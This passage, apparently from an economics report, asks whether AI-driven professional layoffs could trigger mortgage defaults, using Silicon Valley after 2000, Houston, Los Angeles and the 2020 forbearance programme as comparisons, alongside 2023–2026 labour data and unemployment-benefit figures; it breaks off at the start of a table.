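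Most people who owned technology shares had not borrowed to buy them either. An engineer whose $100,000 of shares fell 78% still had $22,000 and owed nothing on them. If she had borrowed half the purchase price, the shares would have ended up worth $28,000 less than her debt, though her broker would have sold them long before that. Investors' borrowing against shares peaked at about $280 billion in March 2000, less than 2% of the value of the American stock market. Some technology companies did leave bad debts, above all telecommunications companies such as WorldCom, but the losses fell mostly on bondholders and large banks across the country.

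Local lenders in Silicon Valley were also less exposed to a single place than Texas banks had been. Texas did not allow banks to open branches until 1987, so an ordinary Texas bank depended on one town's economy. *The Morning After* (Brull 2003) describes a Silicon Valley office park that was 80% vacant and had a $150 million loan from Crédit Lyonnais, a French bank. Western banks still lent heavily against commercial property, though. The share of them with over a quarter of their assets in such loans rose from nearly 30% in 1991 to more than half in 2002. They survived partly because they had entered the slump with more capital and had made sounder loans.

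Housing supply is the clearest difference between San Jose and Houston. San Jose had little land left to build on, so job losses did not leave many new houses unsold. Prices had also risen by about half, after inflation, in the three years before the bust. A home bought for $500,000 before the boom might have risen to $750,000 and then fallen to $694,000, still far above a $400,000 mortgage. Even a family that paid $500,000 at the peak, with 20% down, would have owed at most $400,000 on a home worth $462,500.

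Interest rates fell while Silicon Valley was losing jobs. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% at the end of 2000 to 1% in mid-2003. Thirty-year mortgage rates fell from more than 8% in 2000 to less than 6% in 2003, according to the May update of the FDIC's *U.S. Home Prices* (2005). The $2,935 monthly payment on a $400,000 mortgage at 8% would cover a loan of about $490,000 at 6%, so buyers who still had jobs could pay considerably more for a house. Laid-off engineers could seldom refinance, but they could sell to those buyers.

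Savings helped too, though it is hard to say by how much. *Tech Stocks and House Prices in California* (Krainer and Furlong, 2000) linked the region's soaring house prices partly to share wealth and the wide use of stock options. Anyone who had sold shares before the crash had savings to draw on, but unexercised options became worthless. Other people left the county, though births and new arrivals must have made up for the departures, since the population stayed at roughly 1.7 million. Many of those who left were probably renters with no mortgage to default on, which would explain why departures hurt house prices much less than in the oil cities.

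Neither scarce land nor falling interest rates is enough by itself to stop house prices from falling. In Houston, prices sank even as mortgage rates fell from about 13% in 1983 to 10% in 1986. Los Angeles is a more worrying comparison because, like Silicon Valley, it had expensive land and many engineers. It lost 12.3% of its jobs over 44 months in the early 1990s, partly because of cuts in defence spending after the Cold War. Mortgage rates fell from about 10% in 1990 to 7% in 1993, but house prices still dropped 19% in five years. Los Angeles banks had weaker capital and had lent heavily on overbuilt commercial property, and many of the 91 western bank failures were in southern California.

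The San Francisco Fed also points to how long the job losses lasted. Los Angeles lost much of its aerospace industry permanently, whereas the slump in technology spending looked temporary, and American companies were buying more equipment again by late 2003. Homeowners can live on savings during a temporary slump, but not indefinitely. If AI replaces professional workers permanently, Los Angeles in the 1990s may be a better guide than Silicon Valley after 2000.

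### From a region to a nation

If the whole United States lost jobs at San Jose's rate, about 26 million would disappear, three times as many as employers cut in 2008–2010. Wolf Street's *As Tech Jobs Plunge in San Francisco Silicon Valley Housing Reacts* (2025) puts the losses in two neighbouring counties at a similar 16% and notes that a national decline of that size would amount to a depression. The region avoided a depression largely because of conditions elsewhere.

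A laid-off worker in Houston or San Jose could look for a job in another state. While Houston's unemployment rate was climbing in 1986, the national rate fell from 7.3% to 6.8%. A Houston accountant who found work in Atlanta could keep paying the mortgage or, if the house sold for less than the loan balance, at least make up the difference. If accountants were losing their jobs in every city at once, moving would not help, and more people would run out of savings.

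The effect on house prices is less clear. Much of the fall in the oil cities happened because residents left, and people cannot leave a country as easily as a city. A nationwide loss of professional jobs would therefore be less likely to leave one home in six empty, except in expensive cities where people live mainly for the work. But buyers from healthier places could not support prices in the worst-hit ones, so the national fall could be smaller or larger than Houston's 23%.

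Lenders also had outside help. The FDIC spent $15.3 billion on south-western bank failures from 1986 to 1994, half of its total for all bank failures, and banks in the rest of the country helped pay for it through their insurance premiums. The FDIC's insurance fund had its first operating loss, $4.2 billion, in 1988, according to *Chapter Eleven -- 1988*. Healthy banks from other states also bought the failing ones. Within about a decade, out-of-state banks went from almost no presence in Texas to holding 54% of its deposits, according to American Banker's *Deep in the Hearts of Texans*. In a national slump, the likely buyers would have losses too, and premiums from healthy banks would cover less of the cost.

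Spreading losses between regions can also spread financial trouble. Penn Square, a one-office bank in an Oklahoma City shopping mall, made reckless oil loans and sold many of them to bigger banks. Continental Illinois in Chicago bought $1 billion of them, more than twice Penn Square's assets. Penn Square failed in July 1982, and Continental later suffered a run connected with those loans and needed a federal rescue in 1984. The Dallas Fed explains that after the 1980s, interstate banking and mortgage securitisation spread much of Texas's property risk more widely. That protects lenders against a slump in Texas, but does little if every state slumps at once.

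Customers outside the region also limited the layoff–spending loop. A Silicon Valley chipmaker sold its products worldwide, so its sales did not depend on its former employees' spending. In a national slump, far more of a company's lost customers would be people whom other American companies had laid off.

Texas alone may be too pessimistic a model for AI, because drivers, airlines and factories elsewhere in the country gained much of what Texans lost when oil became cheap. AI would also produce gains, many of them for customers and shareholders in the same country as the people who lost their jobs. In that respect, the whole United States in 1986 is a better comparison, and it had no recession. But Texas had only about 7% of American jobs, and professionals earn a much larger share of national income.

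A national slump could also draw a stronger policy response than a regional one. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the whole country, so it could not cut them just because Houston was in trouble. Silicon Valley's slump coincided with a national recession, when the Federal Reserve was already cutting rates. Mass layoffs across the country would give the Federal Reserve a strong reason to cut rates and Congress a strong reason to support incomes. Rate cuts would help most with homes that still had employed buyers, and less with office towers whose tenants no longer needed enough staff to fill them.

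## The 2020 pandemic: mass unemployment without a mortgage crisis

In April 2020, as governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of COVID-19, American employers cut 20.5 million jobs, more than twice as many as in the whole slump of 2008–2010. Yet house prices rose and no wave of foreclosures followed. The pandemic is therefore the best available test of whether a government can prevent layoffs from causing losses for lenders.

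Beach (2020) reported in the *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release* that the unemployment rate had reached 14.7%, the highest in a series that goes back to 1948. The true rate may have been almost 5 percentage points higher, because interviewers recorded many people whose workplaces had closed as employed but absent from work. But 18.1 million of the 23.1 million unemployed were on temporary layoff, meaning they expected to return to their jobs.

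Most of the workers who lost their jobs were not professionals. Hotels, restaurants and entertainment lost 7.7 million jobs, or 47% of their total. Computer systems design lost 93,000, and architecture and engineering lost 85,000. So many low-paid workers left the payrolls that average hourly pay rose by $1.34 in a month.

### Into forbearance and out again

The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, gave borrowers with federally backed mortgages the right to pause payments for up to a year, which the government later extended to 18 months. To get this pause, known as forbearance, borrowers only had to tell their servicer, the company that collects the payments, that the pandemic had hurt their finances. Federally backed mortgages made up about two thirds of the market, and private lenders routinely offered pauses too.

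The data firm Black Knight counted 4.76 million homeowners in forbearance on 26 May, as the economics blog Calculated Risk reported in *Black Knight* (2020). The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Chart of the Week* puts the peak at almost 4.3 million, in June. Either figure is about 9% of the roughly 50 million homeowners with mortgages. About a third of those who enrolled in the first three months kept paying, according to *Lessons Learned from Mortgage Borrower Policies and Outcomes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gerardi, Lambie-Hanson and Willen, 2022). These borrowers seem to have wanted insurance in case they lost their jobs.

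The Philadelphia Fed's *Lessons Learned from the CARES Act Mortgage Forbearance Program and Its Aftermath* (2023) followed the 8.5 million borrowers who entered forbearance in the first year.

| Outcome by about the end of 2022 | Share of borrowers |
|---|---|
| Caught up without help | 22.5% |
| Caught up through a repayment plan | 22.7% |
| Moved the missed payments to the end of the loan (deferral) | 18.1% |
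| Received new loan terms (modification), including trials | 17.3% |
| Paid off the loan while in forbearance or behind | 11.7% |
| Still in forbearance or behind | 7.8% |
| Defaulted | 0.1% |

The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Share of Mortgage Loans in Forbearance Decreases to 0.29% in October* (2023) gives a breakdown with far fewer repayment plans and more deferrals. It counts exits rather than borrowers, so someone who left forbearance and came back appears twice. In both sources, about one in six needed a modification.

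The 0.1% figure is too early to be the final count, because a federal ban on foreclosures had lasted until July 2021. *Stabilizing Vulnerable Homeowners in a Time of Crisis* (Moulton, Drost and colleagues, 2026) cites later figures for borrowers who had ever been in forbearance. By February 2024, 1% of them had lost their homes or were in foreclosure, and 85% were paying normally or had paid off their loans.

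Rising house prices made many of these exits possible. The median borrower in Gerardi and colleagues' study lived in an area where prices rose 9.8% in the year after February 2020, and ended that year with equity of more than 45% of the home's value. Borrowers who couldn't resume payments could therefore sell. The Philadelphia Fed notes that the 11.7% who paid off their loans, about a million people, would have been more likely to default if prices had been weak.

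The personal saving rate also rose, from about 7% of after-tax income at the start of 2020 to more than 30% in April, as people received government money and had fewer places to spend it.

### Which policies did the work

To separate the effects of the main policies, Gerardi and colleagues track scheduled mortgage payments as a share of households' after-tax income. Lost income alone would have raised this ratio by about 0.2 percentage points. Forbearance alone would have lowered it by about the same amount in the first months. Lower mortgage rates had a similar effect, but it took more than a year to build up. Income support, mainly unemployment benefits and stimulus cheques, lowered the ratio more than forbearance and lower rates combined in all but one quarter. Overall, the ratio fell by about 0.55 percentage points, or 13%, in a year.

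This is an average over all households, including the many who kept their jobs and got cheques anyway, so it makes the unemployed look better off than they were. Lisa Dettling and Lauren Lambie-Hanson came closer to the people in trouble by comparing places by how much of their residents' lost income federal programmes had replaced. Where support was one standard deviation more generous, a fairly typical difference between places, the share of mortgages in arrears or forbearance was about 2 percentage points lower, or roughly a quarter.

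Benefits were generous because Congress added $600 a week to whatever the state paid. Someone who had earned $600 a week and received half of that in ordinary benefits now got $900, more than their old wage. But the larger benefits were not widely paid until May, and some people in Florida waited several weeks. Forbearance was already helping borrowers at the beginning of April.

Goodman and Zhu, whose work Moulton and colleagues summarise, estimate that forbearance reduced the rate at which Fannie Mae loans at least 90 days behind went into foreclosure by 46%. Some of that reduction may reflect differences between borrowers who ask their servicer for help and those who don't, which loan records don't show. Even without forbearance, late payers in 2020 did better than those in 2016, probably because of rising house prices and income support.

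The Federal Reserve cut its main rate by 1.5 points in March, to almost zero, and committed to buying at least $200 billion of mortgage securities. A typical borrower who refinanced saved about $280 a month. But borrowers in forbearance had to end it and make three payments before they could refinance, and higher-income borrowers refinanced about twice as often as others. Cheap loans mostly helped people who still had jobs, including the homebuyers who kept house prices rising.

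Employers called people back quickly. The only policy that may have contributed to this was the loans that helped small firms keep their staff. New missed payments surged in May and June and fell back in July. The share of borrowers behind on their mortgages took about three times as long to halve after the 2008 crisis as it did in the pandemic. It also helped that the layoffs fell on lower-paid workers, many of whom rented and had no mortgage. Income support and the fast recovery were probably the two essential reasons there was no mortgage crisis, with forbearance covering the weeks before the money came. Rising house prices then protected lenders from losses on the minority of borrowers whose income had not recovered.

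Forbearance could have left mortgage servicers short of cash. Servicers have to keep paying the investors who own mortgage securities even when borrowers pay nothing, and many are nonbank companies that rely on short-term loans. In 2020 Fannie Mae cut the period for which servicers had to advance this money from twelve months to four. Ginnie Mae, the agency that guarantees securities backed by government-insured loans, offered emergency funding. Fewer borrowers asked for forbearance than expected, and the refinancing boom brought servicers plenty of cash. Servicers might not have that income in a slump when few people could refinance.

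### Did unemployment benefits prevent foreclosures before?

If income support mattered so much in 2020, it should also have helped in the earlier recession, when house prices were falling. Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2014), in *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance*, tested this by comparing states. They checked whether laid-off homeowners became less likely to fall behind on their mortgages, relative to employed neighbours, when a state raised its maximum unemployment benefit. An extra $3,600 in maximum benefits reduced delinquency among the laid-off by 0.9 percentage points, about 15% of the increase that a layoff normally causes. The effect held even for people who owed more than 120% of their home's value.

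In the published version of the paper, they estimated from these results that the federal extensions of benefits prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures between 2008 and 2013, according to the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018). That is two thirds more than the government's two main mortgage-relief programmes prevented together.

The estimate is less reliable than its fame suggests. Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, points out that many states tie their maximum benefit to average local wages, so benefits rise where the economy is doing well. Laid-off people in those places may keep up their mortgages because of the stronger economy rather than the higher benefits. When Kessler allowed for this, the estimated effect of the federal extensions shrank by 42% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Reducing the headline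 figure by 42% would leave about 750,000 foreclosures prevented, with a wide margin of error.

The 1.3 million is also a calculation, not a count of foreclosures. *UI Benefit Expansions and Local Financial Distress* explains that it multiplies an effect on individual households by the size of the extensions, which leaves out any effect on the wider economy. Arslan, Degerli and colleagues add that people save less and borrow more when they can count on generous benefits, so they may be more exposed in a recession. Benefits very likely prevented some foreclosures, since most defaults follow a loss of income, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

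### A laid-off worker on $180,000

State unemployment benefits typically replace about half of a worker's wages, up to a weekly cap. The cap affects about half of recipients and nearly all well-paid professionals. California set its cap at $450 a week in 2005 and had not raised it two decades later. The state normally pays benefits for up to 26 weeks.

One example is a Californian who earned $180,000 a year and has a $3,500 monthly mortgage payment. The formula would give her half her salary, about $1,730 a week, but the cap cuts that by almost three quarters. The table also includes Citrini's product manager, who goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 driving for Uber.

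| Source of income | Monthly amount before tax | Left after the mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Former salary | $15,000 | $11,500 |
| California benefit | $1,950 | −$1,550 |
| California benefit plus the 2020 supplement | $4,550 | $1,050 |
| Driving for Uber | $3,750 | $250 |

Over 26 weeks the ordinary benefit comes to $11,700, enough for a little over three mortgage payments. Limits vary widely by state. In 2011, a worker could collect at most about $28,000 over a whole spell of unemployment in Massachusetts and $6,000 in Mississippi, according to Hsu and colleagues. Even the 2020 supplement, which gave many low-paid workers more than their old wages, would bring the Californian's income to just 30% of her old salary. Congress could protect professionals better by raising the cap or paying a percentage of lost salary, but the largest cheques would then go to people who used to earn the most.

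Suppose she has $30,000 in savings and spends $4,000 a month on everything except the mortgage. If she keeps paying the mortgage, her savings run out in a little over five months. With forbearance, they last more than ten, even though her benefits stop after six. If she finds a similar job in month eight, she will still have savings left.

### When the income does not return

If she finds only the Uber job, forbearance has only postponed the problem. After twelve months she owes $42,000 in missed payments. A deferral would move that sum to the end of the loan without interest, and her monthly payment would return to $3,500, or 93% of her new pre-tax income.

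A modification could lower her payment, but not by much. If she has a fairly new 30-year loan at 6%, stretching it to 40 years reduces the payment to about $3,210, but adding the $42,000 to the balance raises the payment to about $3,440. The Philadelphia Fed describes a scheme that could temporarily cut payments by up to 25% for borrowers with loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which mainly serves buyers with less money. A 25% cut would lower her payment to $2,625, which is still 70% of her pay.

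Before the 2008 crisis, lenders often gave struggling borrowers time by adding missed payments to the loan balance, and this frequently worked. It stopped working during the crisis, according to research that Gerardi and colleagues cite, because more people were losing their jobs and staying unemployed longer.

Money that borrowers don't have to repay works better. After 2010, a federal programme, the Hardest Hit Fund, covered unemployed owners' mortgage payments for up to 18 months in some states. Moulton and colleagues found that it lowered recipients' chance of default within four years by 26 percentage points, or 41%, compared with similar owners across a state line in the same metropolitan area. This is strong evidence for replacing income, though most recipients could eventually look for work in a recovering economy. For someone whose salary has gone for good, even 18 months of covered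 payments may only delay the sale of their home.

If she has equity, she can sell the home and repay the lender, as many borrowers did after 2020. But demand for homes was strong during the pandemic. If thousands of professionals in the same city were selling for the same reason, forbearance might at least spread their sales over a longer period. Elliot Anenberg and Therese Scharlemann found that forbearance reduced new listings and supported local prices in 2020. If the job losses were permanent, many of those homes would still come up for sale later.

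### Room to act in late 2026

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve could cut its main rate by only 1.5 percentage points. It entered 2026 with more room, at 3.5–3.75%, but inflation could make it reluctant to cut. McBride (2026) reports in *MBA* that wages were rising more slowly than prices in the autumn of 2026. If automation raised prices at first, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, deciding whether to cut would be even harder.

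The federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 6% of national output. Before the pandemic, in 2019, it was just under $1 trillion, or 4.6%. The government could still borrow in an emergency, as it did in 2020, when Congress let the deficit rise to $3.1 trillion. But the larger deficit makes a programme lasting many years harder to pay for, and mass layoffs of well-paid people would also cut deeply into income-tax revenue.

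Mortgage relief has narrowed, though more for some borrowers than others. The Federal Housing Administration (2025) ended its pandemic options in September 2025 and limited borrowers to one permanent form of relief every 24 months. It argued that the looser rules had set many borrowers up for failure and let others abuse the system. Since October 2025, borrowers have also had to complete a trial payment plan first. *FHA Loss-Mit Waterfall Change Drives Up Delinquencies* (Willey, 2026) links this change to more missed payments. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, also suspects the loss of pandemic-era relief is adding to borrowers' difficulties.

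Professionals are more likely to have loans backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, where the changes are milder. Under Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2026-02* (2026), servicers have granted forbearance for at most three months at a time since May, instead of six. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter 2026-01* (2026) sets the same three-month limit and keeps the total limit at 12 months. Servicers of Freddie Mac loans must also classify a hardship as temporary or permanent, according to Orrick's *Freddie Mac issues bulletin updating servicing policies* (2026). This could be hard to judge three months after a software engineer is laid off. Very large mortgages often fall outside these programmes, and most banks follow similar rules but are not required to.

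There are good reasons to expect the government to act again. In 2020 it needed a new law to create mass forbearance, but much of the machinery is now permanent. The government also has money at stake, because federal agencies insured or guaranteed 67% of mortgages in mid-2021, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lose an average of $72,000 on each bad loan they have to dispose of. Citing 2008 and 2020, Michael Merritt, who runs default care at BOK Financial, said in an article carried by WTOP that lenders have "more tools in our tool belt today". Those tools can delay foreclosures or lower payments somewhat, but only Congress could replace professional salaries on a large scale.

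The government's record on delivering relief quickly is mixed. Congress passed the CARES Act within weeks because the shock was sudden, almost everyone could see it, and governments had ordered the closures. But the main scheme for modifying mortgages after 2008 needed about a year to reach full capacity, and applicants to the Hardest Hit Fund typically waited six months. The $10 billion pandemic fund for struggling homeowners started after most borrowers had left forbearance.

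Layoffs caused by AI would probably build gradually, while economists argued about whether AI was responsible. If a fifth of all workers had professional jobs exposed to AI and one in ten of those workers became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only 2 points, from 4.1% in October 2026 to 6.1%. In the 2008 recession, the length of federal benefit extensions depended on each state's overall unemployment rate, so a similar rule could extend benefits only briefly in a crisis among professionals. A product manager who had started driving for Uber would not count as unemployed and would probably receive no benefits.

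## White-collar jobs and spending in the United States, 2023–2026

White-collar employment in the United States has been falling since the spring of 2023, mostly because employers have hired fewer people. Up to late 2026, they had laid off very few. This slowdown in hiring is a much milder shock for lenders than the layoffs in Citrini's scenario, because a graduate who can't find a first job is much less likely to have a mortgage than a laid-off product manager.

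### Few layoffs, but little hiring

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, November 2026 | 4.0% |
| Change in payroll jobs, November | −6,000 |
| Hourly pay, change over a year | +3.0% |
| Consumer prices, change over about a year | +3.7% |
| Layoffs and dismissals in October, as a share of jobs | 1.0% |
| Hires in October | 3.4% |
| Resignations in October | 2.1% |
| Job openings in October | 4.6% |

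The first four figures come from Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, and the rest from Irwin (2026), *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*.

Unemployment fell by a tenth of a point in November mainly because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. People who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed at 6.9 million. If the million people who left were all looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6%. That estimate is high, since many of them have probably retired or left the country, but it is still less than half the 10.2% in Citrini's scenario.

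Economists had expected about 90,000 new jobs in November. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the two previous months, leaving average growth of 47,000 a month since September. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics nevertheless called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that employers had almost nobody left to hire. The pay figures don't fit that explanation well, because pay would probably be rising faster than prices if employers were competing for scarce workers. But pay is still rising in dollars, so a fixed mortgage payment takes a slightly smaller share of the average worker's income each year, even as groceries take more.

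The layoff rate is about half what it was in early 2009, but the hiring rate is close to what it was in 2013, when unemployment was above 7%. Few people are losing their jobs, but those who do may need a long time to find another. Whether their savings run out depends largely on how long they are out of work.

Job openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two areas where AI might be expected to replace people. Their combined increase was larger than the national increase of 214,000. This is not what a collapse in professional work would look like, though one month of data proves little and the openings had not yet raised the hiring rate. AI is also creating some jobs for now. Rainey links November's 13,000 new manufacturing jobs to AI investment, so a fall in that investment could also cause layoffs.

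### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued along its 2005–2019 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the actual number as about 31.9 million, against 33.4 million on that path, a shortfall of 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall consists of jobs that were never added.

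The two groups write that the missing workers have not lost jobs but are "not being hired in the first place". A company that stopped hiring would lose 22% of its workforce in a year if 2.1% of its staff resigned each month, the national average. Many professionals change jobs less often, but at half that rate the company would still lose 12%. White-collar employment fell by only about 2% in three and a half years, so employers must have replaced most of the people who left.

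Shrinking without layoffs depends on people resigning. When other employers aren't hiring, fewer people leave, so a company that wants to cut costs quickly has to lay people off. The resignation rate fell slightly in October. If it keeps falling while AI keeps improving, layoffs could rise even if employers don't want to shrink any faster than before.

The estimate of 1.5 million depends heavily on the trend used to calculate it. Companies hired unusually large numbers of people in 2021 and 2022, and part of the later decline reversed that hiring. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates may also have held back hiring. A shrinking labour force would leave employment in almost any industry below its earlier trend. But general weakness can't fully explain the decline, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell.

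### How much of this is due to AI

The best-known evidence comes from payroll records held by the company ADP. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sort occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of the tasks AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

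Employment of young people in the exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the less exposed ones it grew by about 10%. The 19% is the gap between the two groups, not a fall in jobs. With November 2022 employment set to 100 in each group, 89 is about 19% below 110.

Several details suggest that AI contributed to the decline. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when technology companies are excluded. It also seems to come from reduced hiring rather than more departures. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds the same pattern inside companies that adopted AI coding tools. These companies hired fewer early-career workers from outside but didn't lose more of their existing staff, and their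 demand shifted towards more experienced workers.

Other evidence weakens the case that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. Meng and Chen add that young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI chatbots. They cite a study that found more entry-level hiring at companies using GitHub's AI coding assistant. AI is probably one cause of the weak market for new graduates, but nobody has reliably measured its share.

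Studies of workers of all ages usually find no effect of AI on employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, which compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, again found no clear link in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Meng and Chen examine how large an effect such a study could miss.

In surveys, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI for 4.1–6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saving 1.4–2.2% of all their hours. An hour spent with AI therefore saved roughly 0.36 of an hour. If employers had converted every saved hour into lower employment, employment would have fallen by 0.36 for each unit of working time done with AI. This is the benchmark on Meng and Chen's scale.

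In the paper's re-estimate of the Budget Lab comparison, employment grew about 1% more in the exposed occupations than in the others between early 2022 and early 2026. The margin of error ran from a relative fall of about 5% to a rise of about 8%. Full conversion would have caused a relative fall of 4% to 5%, just inside that range. In the paper's units, the estimate is consistent with a response of up to 0.39, slightly above the benchmark of 0.36.

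The result is borderline. One variant of the test ruled out full conversion until Meng and Chen ran many more simulations. They must also assume that people in exposed occupations use AI in proportion to their exposure, which nobody has checked occupation by occupation. The best single estimate is that exposed occupations did slightly better than the others, so the result is not evidence that jobs disappeared.

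About 166 million Americans have jobs, so 1.4–2.2% of working hours is equivalent to the work of 2.3–3.6 million people. That is a quarter to two fifths of the number of jobs employers cut in 2008–2010. If that many more people were now looking for work, unemployment would be 5.3–6.1% instead of 4.0%. So if AI has eliminated jobs on this scale, most of the people affected must have found other work or left the labour force.

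In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use with official records of pay and hours. They found no effect on either two years after chatbots arrived, and could rule out changes larger than 2%. Users saved about 3% of their time, according to Fortune (2025), so the saved time is unlikely to have translated fully into changes in pay or hours. Futurism reports that more than 80% of workers said they used the saved time for more work, while fewer than 10% said they took it off. Young Danes in jobs exposed to AI have also lost ground, but Meng and Chen note that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI.

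Danish employers were mostly using chatbots that could draft an email or a job advertisement. The AI agents of late 2026 can finish much longer tasks on their own, so the Danish result is better evidence about 2023 and 2024 than about the next few years. Danish workers also received only 3–7% of the productivity gains as higher pay. This matters for the layoff–spending loop because, if later tools save much more time and workers still receive so little of the benefit, their spending will not rise with output.

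### Young people without mortgages

The people who have suffered most so far are young, and few of them have a mortgage. The median first-time buyer was 40 years old in the National Association of Realtors' 2025 survey. Even if that survey overstates the age by several years, most 24-year-olds don't have a home loan. Their difficulties reduce national income but cause few of the missed mortgage payments in the second link of the chain.

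The lost spending is also small. If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs would have paid $80,000, and the people who would have held them earn $40,000 elsewhere, total wages are $60 billion a year lower. If those people would have spent 85 cents of each lost dollar, as in Chen's model, spending falls by $51 billion a year, about a quarter of 1% of US consumer spending.

Home purchases would probably fall before missed mortgage payments rose. If one in fifteen of the missing 1.5 million would have bought a first home each year, about 100,000 purchases would be lost annually, roughly 2% of sales. That alone would not cause a crash. But laid-off engineers in San Jose avoided default largely because people with jobs bought their homes, and a generation that starts its career late will include fewer such buyers. The effect would build slowly and might peak just when older professionals needed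 to sell.

Student loans are a more immediate problem. A graduate who owes $30,000 at 6.5% over ten years has to pay about $340 a month, which is hard to manage on part-time wages. If all 1.5 million missing workers owed that much and repaid nothing, the loss would be $45 billion. The federal government has made more than nine tenths of all student loans, so taxpayers would bear nearly all of the loss and no bank would fail. The damage to borrowers would last longer, because missed payments lower their credit scores and make it harder to get a mortgage. Some of the cost would also fall on parents, who may have mortgages of their own.

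### Do the top tenth of earners do half the spending?

Job losses among well-paid people reduce spending more than the same number of losses elsewhere. How much more depends on high earners' share of consumer spending. In a widely cited estimate from early 2025, the research firm Moody's Analytics found that the top tenth of earners, households making about $250,000 a year or more, accounted for 49.7% of consumer spending, up from about 36% three decades earlier.

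Surveys that ask people what they buy give a much lower estimate of high earners' share of spending. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2023, the top fifth of households by income did a little under 40% of the spending, and the top tenth did roughly a quarter.

Neither method measures spending by the rich well. Moody's estimates each income group's income and saving, largely from data on wealth, and treats the difference as spending, so any error in the saving estimate becomes an error in spending. Rich households are less likely to take part in the survey, and people forget or leave out purchases. For comparable items, the survey captures only about three quarters of the spending in the national accounts.

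The survey's omissions are not large enough to explain the gap. If total spending is 100, and the survey captures 75, a quarter of which is by the top tenth, then the top tenth's recorded spending is about 19. Even adding all of the missing 25 to that would bring its share to only 44%. Since other households also forget purchases, the true figure is more likely to be around a third than a half.

The effect of layoffs on total spending depends on this share. If 5% of the top tenth lost their main salary and cut their spending by a fifth, total spending would fall by 0.5% using Moody's share and 0.25% using the survey's. The top tenth also includes business owners and retired investors, who have no salary to lose. A fall in share prices would hurt them, but AI might equally make them richer.

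Citrini assumes that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. Lost salaries alone can hardly explain such a large fall. Even if white-collar households did all of the country's discretionary spending, and the 2% who lost their jobs stopped theirs entirely, spending would fall by 2%, unless the layoffs mainly hit the best paid. The rest would have to come from later rounds of the layoff–spending loop or from people who still have jobs but are afraid of losing them. Those workers could plausibly cut back enough, since the employed 98% would need to reduce their spending by only 1–2%. But Citrini's figure then depends on how frightened people become, which can't be determined from estimates of the top tenth's share.

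### What people spend after losing a job

*Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) used Chase's bank account records to track people receiving unemployment benefits. Their spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% when they became unemployed, then by less than 1% a month while the benefits lasted, and by another 12% when the benefits ran out.

The second drop is surprising because people know months in advance when their benefits will end. Someone who planned ahead would cut back gradually and keep some money for later. Ganong and Noel conclude that many people are too focused on the present to do this.

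The 6% figure is a poor guide to high earners because benefits are capped. Benefits replace only 13% of the salary of the Californian who earned $180,000. Her income drops sharply as soon as she loses her job, rather than when the benefits end, and she has to use savings to pay for expenses that benefits would cover for other people. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median household in the top tenth by income had about $110,000 in bank accounts. If such a household spent $12,000 a month and had no income apart from California's benefit, the money would last about ten months, roughly twice as long as the Californian's $30,000.

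If people who lose their jobs spend their savings the way Ganong and Noel found people spend unemployment benefits, they will spend fairly normally until the money is nearly gone and then cut back sharply. A wave of professional layoffs might therefore have little effect on shops or lenders for two or three quarters, much as Citrini's memo describes. Low arrears in the first months would be poor evidence that borrowers were coping.

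### What people earn afterwards

Most people who lose a good job eventually find another, but often at lower pay. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who had worked for at least three years at a larger firm and lost their jobs in a mass layoff. Their lost earnings over the next 20 years, with later years given less weight, equaled 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

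The table applies these averages to someone earning $180,000 with a $3,500 mortgage payment. It spreads the loss evenly over the 20 years, although actual losses are largest at the start. The last row shows Citrini's product manager, assuming she drives for Uber for the whole period.

| Situation | Total loss, in years of old pay | Total loss | Average cut in pay | Mortgage as a share of pay before tax |
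|---|---|---|---|---|
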